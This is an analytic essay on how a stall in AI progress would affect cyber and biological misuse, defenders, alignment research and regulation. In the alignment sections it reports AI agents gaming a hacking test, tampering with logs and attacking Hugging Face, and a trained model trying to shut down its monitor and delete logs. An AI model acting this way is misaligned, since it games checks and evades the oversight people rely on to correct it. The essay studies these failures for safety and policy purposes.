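The damage has been limited. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the British attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. The NCSC found that attackers used no new weaknesses, and that the tools didn't let a typical attacker do anything they couldn't do before. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier version.

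The NCSC's other statements that autumn make the rise look less dramatic. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November the agency warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at anything like the rate at which software makers were finding them. AI-assisted attacks had increased, though less than discoveries of flaws.

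These incidents are good evidence that the spread of capable models increases the volume of crime, but poor evidence about catastrophe, since none came close to causing mass death. One possible reason is that open-weight models were still weak at the hardest step of an attack. In July, a joint British and American test ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs website code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the program run any instructions. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. A year into a stall, followers would have closed much of that gap, so criminals could probably do more by then than the attacks of autumn 2026 suggest.

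### Biology

Biological misuse is more likely to cause mass death, because a contagious pathogen can kill people far from where it was released. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which can't be downloaded.

The best evidence on how much models help comes from two kinds of test, which support different conclusions. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) consists of practical questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts. This suggests a novice with a model could get better advice than most experts could give.

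*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether such advice helps people do the work, in a randomised trial. 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results gives an estimated 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered performance, to 2.62.

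A 1.4-fold gain at each of five steps would multiply the chance of completing all five by about 5.4 (1.4⁵). The completion rates did not show such an increase, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger. It is therefore a reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into danger, but only weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

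There is even less evidence for open-weight models. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. GLM-5.2 is fairly willing to help with sensitive biology, but nobody has shown publicly whether its help would make a difference in a laboratory.

### Why the level of the plateau matters

Researchers who study open-weight models usually ask about marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. Beam's developer used this reasoning in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) to rate the open-weight model's hacking risk as limited, partly because Beam adds little to the tools already available and partly because open release also helps defenders. Other open-weight models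 were already better at hacking than Beam.

Judging a model by the risk it adds to what is already available works for one release at a time. But while the frontier is advancing, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, yet after ten such releases the public has something far more dangerous than it started with. In a plateau, the baseline stops rising once it reaches the frontier. The first open-weight model at that level adds real risk, but by the twentieth, another release adds almost no risk.

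How much the spread of capable models adds to misuse risk depends on where the frontier stopped. Suppose that small groups can carry out a certain kind of attack only with models above some threshold of capability. If the frontier stopped below that threshold, the probability that any given holder of a model carries out the attack is close to zero, and a hundred times as many holders would add very little risk. If it stopped above the threshold, each additional holder adds to the risk.

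| Frontier when progress stops | If it stalls | If it keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The attack stays out of reach, however widely models spread | The frontier crosses the threshold, and open-weight models follow after the catch-up lag |
| Above the threshold | The capability spreads after the catch-up lag, but nothing stronger follows | The capability spreads after the same lag, and stronger ones follow |

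In both rows, small groups end up with less dangerous models if the frontier stalls. The spread of capable models alone is therefore a weak argument that a plateau would raise misuse risk, and the argument has to be based on how a plateau affects defenders.

A stall could hold back advances like a recent one in hacking. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two models had solved the hardest attack simulation AISI had built, in which AISI had planted no flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If the frontier had stalled in the summer, the developers behind it would now be catching up with models that could not solve this simulation.

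The threshold can move during a stall because people can get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools, as programs like Artex do. If someone found a way to make an already public model much better at hacking, the attack could become possible without a new model.

### A fixed target for defenders

Controls on who may use a dangerous capability get harder to enforce every year. Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can keep track of the most advanced systems by concentrating on a few very large computing clusters. But to keep terrorists from getting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it has to control ever smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would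 have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land.

Toner therefore proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. While only the leading developers have the capability, everyone else can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier.

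A little arithmetic shows where a stall fits in. Let *F* be the months of warning before any model has the capability and *L* the catch-up lag after that. Defenders then have *F* + *L* months. If the stall starts once a model already has the capability, it adds nothing to either number, except where a chip shortage slows the followers too. But if it starts after the forecast and before the capability arrives, and lasts *D* months, defenders have

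*F* + *D* + *L*

If defenders foresee a dangerous capability six months before frontier models reach it, and it becomes widely available six months after that, they have 12 months to prepare. A two-year stall before frontier models reach it would give them 36 months, provided the lag between frontier and widely available models is still six months when progress resumes. The stall doesn't give defenders more time to prepare for a capability that nobody foresaw.

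How they could use that time depends on where they step in on the path to harm. Bernardi and colleagues divide this path into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Controls on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three by reducing the harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. For a power grid, for example, better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them across borders would discourage attacks. Operators who share information about attacks would stop more of them, and spare equipment and rapid repair plans would restore power.

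Toner's suggestions for biology follow the same pattern. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders, health agencies could watch for outbreaks, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted even if the AI threat turned out to be small.

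All of this is easier when the threat stops changing. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and systems that may escape control. A plateau would remove much of that pressure, but people would still have to put protective measures in place. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of British roads, where pedestrian deaths fell over the decades partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because people learned to watch out for cars.

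If AI capability stopped improving, models could find only some of the flaws in existing software. If defenders found and fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws of that kind every month, 7 per cent of those would be left after a year and 0.5 per cent after two. With continued progress, stronger models would keep finding flaws that earlier ones had missed. Programmers would still introduce new flaws during a plateau, but they could check their code with the best available model before releasing it.

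Developers have begun to reduce the stock of flaws. Those who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month of autumn 2026. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to search the government's public code. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says that models are finding flaws there that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover. It is too early to tell whether the stock is shrinking, because you'd expect record numbers of patches both early in a successful clean-up and if the supply of flaws were practically endless.

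### What defenders lose

While the frontier is rising, defenders can have a better model than their attackers. A software company might use this year's best closed model to find every vulnerability that next year's open-weight models could find. The advantage is currently large. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. If the frontier stalled, the advantage would last only until open-weight models caught up, and then both sides would have the same tools.

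Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. By 9 June the company was selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The partners therefore had nearly exclusive access to this class of model for about two months.

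It is not clear how much the defenders in Glasswing gained. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an Epoch AI review from June 2026, found that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws and fix them. A working exploit helps them decide which flaws are urgent, but it is more useful to an attacker. Glasswing is therefore good evidence that a leading developer can give defenders a head start, but weak evidence that a stronger model is what they most need. Two years into a stall, no developer could offer such a head start, though Glasswing's partners would have had the model for two years instead of two months.

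The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a better test of what happens when the head start is short. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and its maintainers published emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

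Defenders with good models found the flaws in time to fix them and avoid the worst outcome. The dangerous period came after the fix was public, while many sites had not yet installed it, because anyone could compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A better model for defenders does little to shorten that period. Website owners can shorten it by updating automatically, and a plateau would give them time to set that up. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours.

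In a plateau, defenders lose the advantage of a stronger model, but the set of flaws that models can find stops growing. A simple calculation compares the two effects. Suppose that today's best models can find 300 undiscovered flaws, and that attackers are first to find a fifth of flaws while defenders have the stronger model, but half once both sides have the same model. In a plateau, attackers eventually find 150 of the 300 first. With continued progress they find only 60 of the 300 first, but suppose newer models can also find another 100 flaws every month, of which attackers find 20 first. After about four and a half months, the attackers' total under continued progress also reaches 150, and from then on it is higher than in the plateau.

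These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much each new generation of models finds that the last one missed. If newer models revealed only five more flaws a month, attackers would find just one of those first, and it would take seven and a half years for the stall to become the safer case overall. The jumps of April and December 2026 suggest that, for hacking, each new generation currently finds a lot that the last one missed.

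Open-weight models also help some defenders. The security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). When AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

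### Where attack may stay easier

Papadatos's objection concerns organisations more than models, so a plateau would not remove it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defence also involves budgets, permissions and people who need the system to keep running. An attacker whose agent crashes a server by mistake can move on, but if a hospital's own agent does so, patients may suffer. The hospital will therefore want a person to approve each step, and that person may be unavailable at night.

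This part of the imbalance could shrink during a stall, because people would have time to learn what a given model can safely do by itself. A harder problem is equipment that nobody can update. "We all have systems we can't patch," Chichester said. If a tenth of the machines in a country's water and power plants can't be patched, they stay exposed however long the stall lasts, while more people become able to attack them. Better models for defenders would not have prevented this added risk either. The remedy is to disconnect the machines from the internet or replace them, which takes years and a lot of money.

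Biology may be the field where attack keeps its advantage longest. A software company can write a patch in a day and send it to every customer, but developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes so long that an epidemic may spread around the world first. A brief lead in AI therefore helps defenders less in biology than in software, and additional years help them more. A plateau would provide those years before the danger arrived if it came before models could give novices substantial help in the laboratory, but after that point screening and stockpiles would have to catch up with a capability that was already spreading.

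## What alignment research could do with the extra time

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. Their work is the main protection against loss of control, and a plateau would give them more time with the same models. How much that would help depends on what they could do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the question about slowing AI down was always "what would you do with the extra time?"

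Amodei thinks alignment researchers had no good use for extra time in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study the misbehaviour directly. Amodei believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

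Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, and they worked mostly on theory and toy experiments. More years of that work would have taught them little about today's agents. If capability plateaued now, they would have plenty of general-purpose systems to study.

### Whether a year or two would be enough

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the work will take much longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to work out within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) with high confidence, even with help from AI systems. In the 2023 essay *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky was unsure whether even decades would be enough, partly because nobody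 can predict when scientific breakthroughs will come in such a young field.

Some of this disagreement is about how much safety to demand. If two years of research cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10, Amodei would be right that the time had greatly reduced the risk, even though it would still be far too high, as Lifland argues. But in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this, and disagrees.

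The underlying dispute is about what kind of problem alignment is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei has to assume that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. If models go wrong mainly because of careless training and weak monitoring, engineers know roughly what to fix, and two years is a long time. If nobody knows how to give a system the same goals as its makers when it is much smarter than they are, careful engineering won't be enough, and the research needed could take any length of time. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. That is some evidence for Amodei's view of current models, but nobody has been able to test the same methods on a superintelligent one.

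We can ask whether one more year would help without settling this dispute. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, weighs the reduction in AI risk from a year's delay against the longer wait for the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases or prevent other disasters. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to someone who counts only people alive today.

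Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk is left. The first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and the yearly reduction stays above 0.75 points for ten years and above 0.1 points for 29. These numbers are invented, but they show why even slow progress on alignment can justify several years of delay.

Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable anyway, because researchers would begin with the easiest improvements. He also warns that the background risk could rise during the delay, for instance if AI gave more people access to biological weapons faster than defences improved. The same could happen during a plateau if strong models spread.

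### Why short delays buy so little

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He would like the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed a training run.

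The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland's estimates cover the two waiting periods and a six-week delay to pretraining. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the gain from a stronger measure, which would let developers use at most 15 per cent of their compute to improve capabilities.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
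|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Stays in force while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, 4 weeks until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |
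| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities | Starts in January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

Lifland's figures are medians, and the estimates for the 60–90 day period have wide distributions. Lifland calls the assumptions behind those estimates generous, since a real rule would probably not start in January or cover every small improvement. The six-week figure may be slightly too low. Even if the true delay were several times longer, it would still last days or weeks.

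Delaying pretraining gains so little time because it holds up only one input. As Kaplan warned, reinforcement learning and the search for better methods continue during the delay, so the run starts with six weeks of improvements in methods. The 42-day delay gains only 2 or 3 days, so developers recover about 95 per cent of the lost time.

A waiting period works differently. Call the wait *w* and suppose that each new model makes research *r* times as fast as the one before. During the wait, the laboratory still works with the old model, and gets through only as much as the new one would have helped it do in *w*/*r* days. The time it loses is therefore

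*w* − *w*/*r* = *w*(1 − 1/*r*)

If each model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the laboratory by 7 days per model. These delays add up over successive models, so the total delay is longer for more distant milestones.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a similar calculation with assumptions that favour Anthropic. He supposes that Anthropic will release six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI, and that research halts completely during each wait. The pledge would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. If the old model kept speeding up research, with *r* equal to 2, the gain would be 42 days. Häggström's main objection is moral. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, and he finds less than three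 months absurdly little when the company could stop instead.

Longer waits can have a larger effect than the formula suggests. If a laboratory builds a new model every two months but has to wait three months before using each one, it always works with an outdated assistant. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this kind of rule a "deployment lag". A "freeze" would instead bar models above a set capability level from doing AI research. A compute cap slows progress immediately, while a lag matters more in the long run, so elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two.

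In a true plateau, developers can't make up the lost time elsewhere, because by definition the frontier as a whole barely rises. A two-year plateau therefore delays more capable models by about two years, minus any time developers later recover using the methods and chips they have built up. That delay is roughly five to twelve times as long as the one from the 60–90 day rule.

A plateau caused by a technical ceiling also lasts longer than a pause that only some developers observe. Carlsmith estimates that, through better algorithms alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Either could then go on to develop dangerous models, which would end the extra time for research. Under a technical ceiling, they would reach the same limit as the leader.

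But nobody would know in advance how long an unplanned plateau would last, so a research team couldn't count on having time for a two-year project. Developers would also still be trying to end the plateau, perhaps with their best people. Carlsmith argues against treating restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He wants safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, and a plateau doesn't create them.

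### What a fixed generation of models could teach

According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei lists four kinds of work that would benefit from more time. One is operational excellence, which includes monitoring models, fixing faulty training environments, and running agents in sandboxes (closed-off computer systems). The others are alignment training, interpretability, and testing. While new models keep arriving, researchers have to choose between explaining an old model's failure and checking the new model, but during a plateau they could do both.

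The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example of a failure that needs explaining. OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a cheat that worked throughout the test, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

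The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast explains why he wants the extra time now.

The agents seemed to be mainly after the highest possible score, according to Defense One (2026). One possible cause is that training had rewarded high scores however the model got them. That alone doesn't explain why so many agents cooperated, or why they attacked an outside company. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, wrote that "we've still only scratched the surface" of what the agents did and why. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one before something worse.

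With more time, researchers could repeat the test, changing one thing at a time to see which change stops the attacks. They might remove the message board, repair the scoring program or reword the instructions. For example, OpenAI has reported that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An easy change may therefore remove most of the behaviour. But the usual setup may only suppress the tendency, in which case a different setup could bring it back.

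Ball describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers produced a failure on purpose by training a model in 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating. In each environment, the model practised a task for a reward that it could also earn by cheating. The researchers then gave the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a hard proof to complete while a monitor checked for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't complete the proof without cheating, it tried to shut down the monitor and delete the log. It tried to get round its restrictions in 38 per cent of sessions with one prompt and 86 per cent with a more aggressive one. The model from before this training did so in 0 and 2 per cent of sessions respectively.

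The two versions differ only in the extra training, so the experiment is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model work against its own safeguards. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Ordinary training mixes sound environments with a few faulty ones, and nobody knows how many faulty ones it takes to cause this behaviour. During a long stall, researchers could find out by training copies of one model with different numbers of faulty environments and comparing the results. They could then test whether repairing the environments removes the behaviour or whether they have to retrain from an earlier version of the model.

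Rare failures take a great many tests to find. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the number of runs *n* that gives testers a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once is

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Testers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in one run in a hundred. If a better setup makes the behaviour a hundred times rarer, they need about 30,000. Falling costs would help during a plateau, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the same money would pay for 16 times as many runs after two years.

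Even a large number of tests can mislead if the model behaves better when it is being watched. Ball notes Amodei's concern that more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could help. Developers know every number in a model but not what the numbers do. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a concept, such as deceiving the user, and then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see if the model's behaviour changes.

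In a 2025 essay, Amodei described the goal of interpretability as something like a precise MRI scanner for AI. He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, but that AI as a whole was ahead of it and advancing very quickly. A plateau would be the simplest way for interpretability to catch up. Researchers could spend two years mapping one model without it becoming obsolete halfway through. They might still find a complete map too complicated to be useful.

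Outsiders could also examine the models for longer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that their team worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Before their investigation, people believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the team found that 700 had. If a team could correct the public account that much in six days, auditors who stayed for a year would probably find much more.

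Longer audits have already begun. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and some were at work there by November. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to Ball, Anthropic's evaluators will be able to publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

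Ball worries that the rest of the knowledge stays inside the company. Her example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two weeks after Anthropic published the Hacker-Opus experiment, the tool's security page still didn't mention that a model might try to evade its safeguards. Secrecy would be a bigger problem in a plateau than it is now, because other developers would be catching up. If only Anthropic knew how to prevent a certain failure, a follower could build an equally capable model that still failed that way. Amodei counts on published safety methods spreading to other companies, and a plateau would give them time to spread.

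### Whether the findings would carry over

Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises a difficulty for his own argument. If studying the models of 2023 revealed little about those of 2026, studying today's models may reveal little about those built after a plateau. He can reply that models have changed in an important way since 2023. They now work as agents and can deceive people, and future models will presumably still do both. That is a good reason to expect some findings to remain useful, but it is unclear how many will.

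OpenAI's hundredfold figure is a reason for caution about generalising findings. If changing the instructions and surrounding software can alter one model's behaviour that much, a finding may not hold for the same model in another setting, let alone for a new model, which could also differ in its training and abilities.

Some alignment work should stay useful longer than other work. A sandbox with no connection to the outside world doesn't depend on how the model inside it thinks, so it could also hold a model of a completely different design, but it would fail against a model clever enough to find a flaw its builders missed. A map of one model's internal activity would be mostly useless for the next, but the tools for making such maps might need only small changes. Cleaner training environments would stay useful as long as developers train models with rewards.

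Monitoring depends more on how the model works. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Developers might one day get better results from "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Larsen and Dean give avoiding neuralese as an example of a safeguard that makes AI development less efficient. If the method that ended a plateau relied on neuralese, years of work on reading written reasoning could suddenly lose much of its value.

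During a plateau, researchers could test how well their methods carry over to newer models. They could develop a method using only models from 2024 and then try it on those from 2025 and 2026. Suppose that a monitor built this way caught 99 per cent of sabotage attempts by the 2024 models, 95 per cent by the 2025 models and 80 per cent by the 2026 models. Nobody should then trust it with a stronger model. If it caught 99 per cent every time, researchers would have some reason to expect it to work on a slightly stronger model, but only weak evidence about how it would handle a sudden jump in capability or a new design.

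### Who would do the research

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and that AI systems will have to do much of the work. He sees the key purpose of restraint as giving alignment research on real AI systems time to succeed, including research done by AI. In a plateau, though, the AI systems helping with this research would also stop improving.

Even if AI models stopped getting more capable, they would get cheaper to run, so the same budget would pay for more copies. Extra copies are useful for work that can be divided, such as reading 70,000 messages from a swarm of agents. They are much less useful if the problem requires an idea that none of the copies can produce.

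Suppose that critical AI is two years away at the present pace, and that improving assistants would on average double the speed of alignment research until then. Researchers would do roughly four years' work at today's speed. A two-year stall beforehand would add two more, even with assistants no better than today's. The total would rise by half, to six years, which is a large gain but still far too little if alignment needs twenty.

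The extra time would also let researchers learn how far to trust their AI assistants. An AI that cheats on tests might also cheat on alignment research, for example by reporting that a safety method works when it doesn't. Researchers could check the same assistant's results for months and find out which tasks it does honestly, instead of having to start these checks again each time the model changes.

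Some of this research could end the plateau. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful, and methods that make training cleaner may also make it more effective. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline.

How much research gets done also depends on money and compute, and there are few public figures for either. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but that phrase could cover a wide range. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish how they divide their compute and an independent auditor to check the figures. In their hypothetical example of such a disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities and 4 per cent for other research, including safety.

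The example shows how much the division of compute could matter in a funding collapse. If the company lost half its compute and kept the same shares, its safety researchers would lose half of theirs. In Larsen and Dean's reallocated budget, the share for other research rises to 11 per cent, so the company could lose almost two-thirds of its compute before this research had less than it started with. A company short of money might well protect the work that brings in customers instead.

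Safety researchers could also lose access to the models they need to study. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* in 2024 that the company's ability to do safety work depended largely on its access to frontier technology. In a stall, weaker companies and universities would gradually gain access to models as good as the best, so staff who lost their jobs at a leading laboratory could continue some of their work at these other institutions, though probably with much less compute.

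*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that compute for safety may matter more than a modest delay. In its economic model, a laboratory divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Even the best plan that also slowed progress by taking compute from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

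Gan's percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly compute turns into safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a stall lasting several years. But its results suggest that the cause of a plateau matters as much for alignment as its length. If the cause were a technical ceiling, larger training runs would no longer produce better models, and some of their compute could go to safety research. After a funding collapse, researchers might have years to study AI systems but too little compute to run them.

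## Whether governments would use the extra time

A plateau would also give governments more time to write laws, hire experts and negotiate with each other. Governments work much more slowly than AI developers, so the extra time could help them a lot. But officials tend to act on what seems urgent, and a plateau could make AI seem less urgent.

### How far laws lag behind models

A comprehensive law can take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's main language model, and legislators adopted it in June 2024. In July 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The current dates below come from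 the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | Unchanged | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | Unchanged | 45 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | Unchanged | 51 |
| Enforcement of those rules begins | August 2026 | Unchanged | 63 |
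| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | August 2026 | December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2027 | August 2028 | 87 |

By December 2027, OpenAI will have released at least three whole-numbered generations of models since the proposal: GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026. Version numbers are a crude measure because developers also make large improvements between these releases.

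METR measures AI progress by the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human programmer would need. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives METR's estimates as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster more recently. Even at seven months per doubling, it would grow more than 2,000-fold in the 79 months between the proposal and December 2027, and nearly fivefold in the 16 months that the Omnibus added.

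A two-year stall during those 79 months would reduce the 11 doublings to about eight. The law would still arrive long after the models it was written for, but it would be much less out of date. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as GPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The EU can move faster when a harm is narrow and well understood. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, and it took effect eight months later, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the proposal. The high-risk rules were harder to put into practice. The EU postponed them so that technical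 standards, guidelines and national authorities would be ready first, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed in December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

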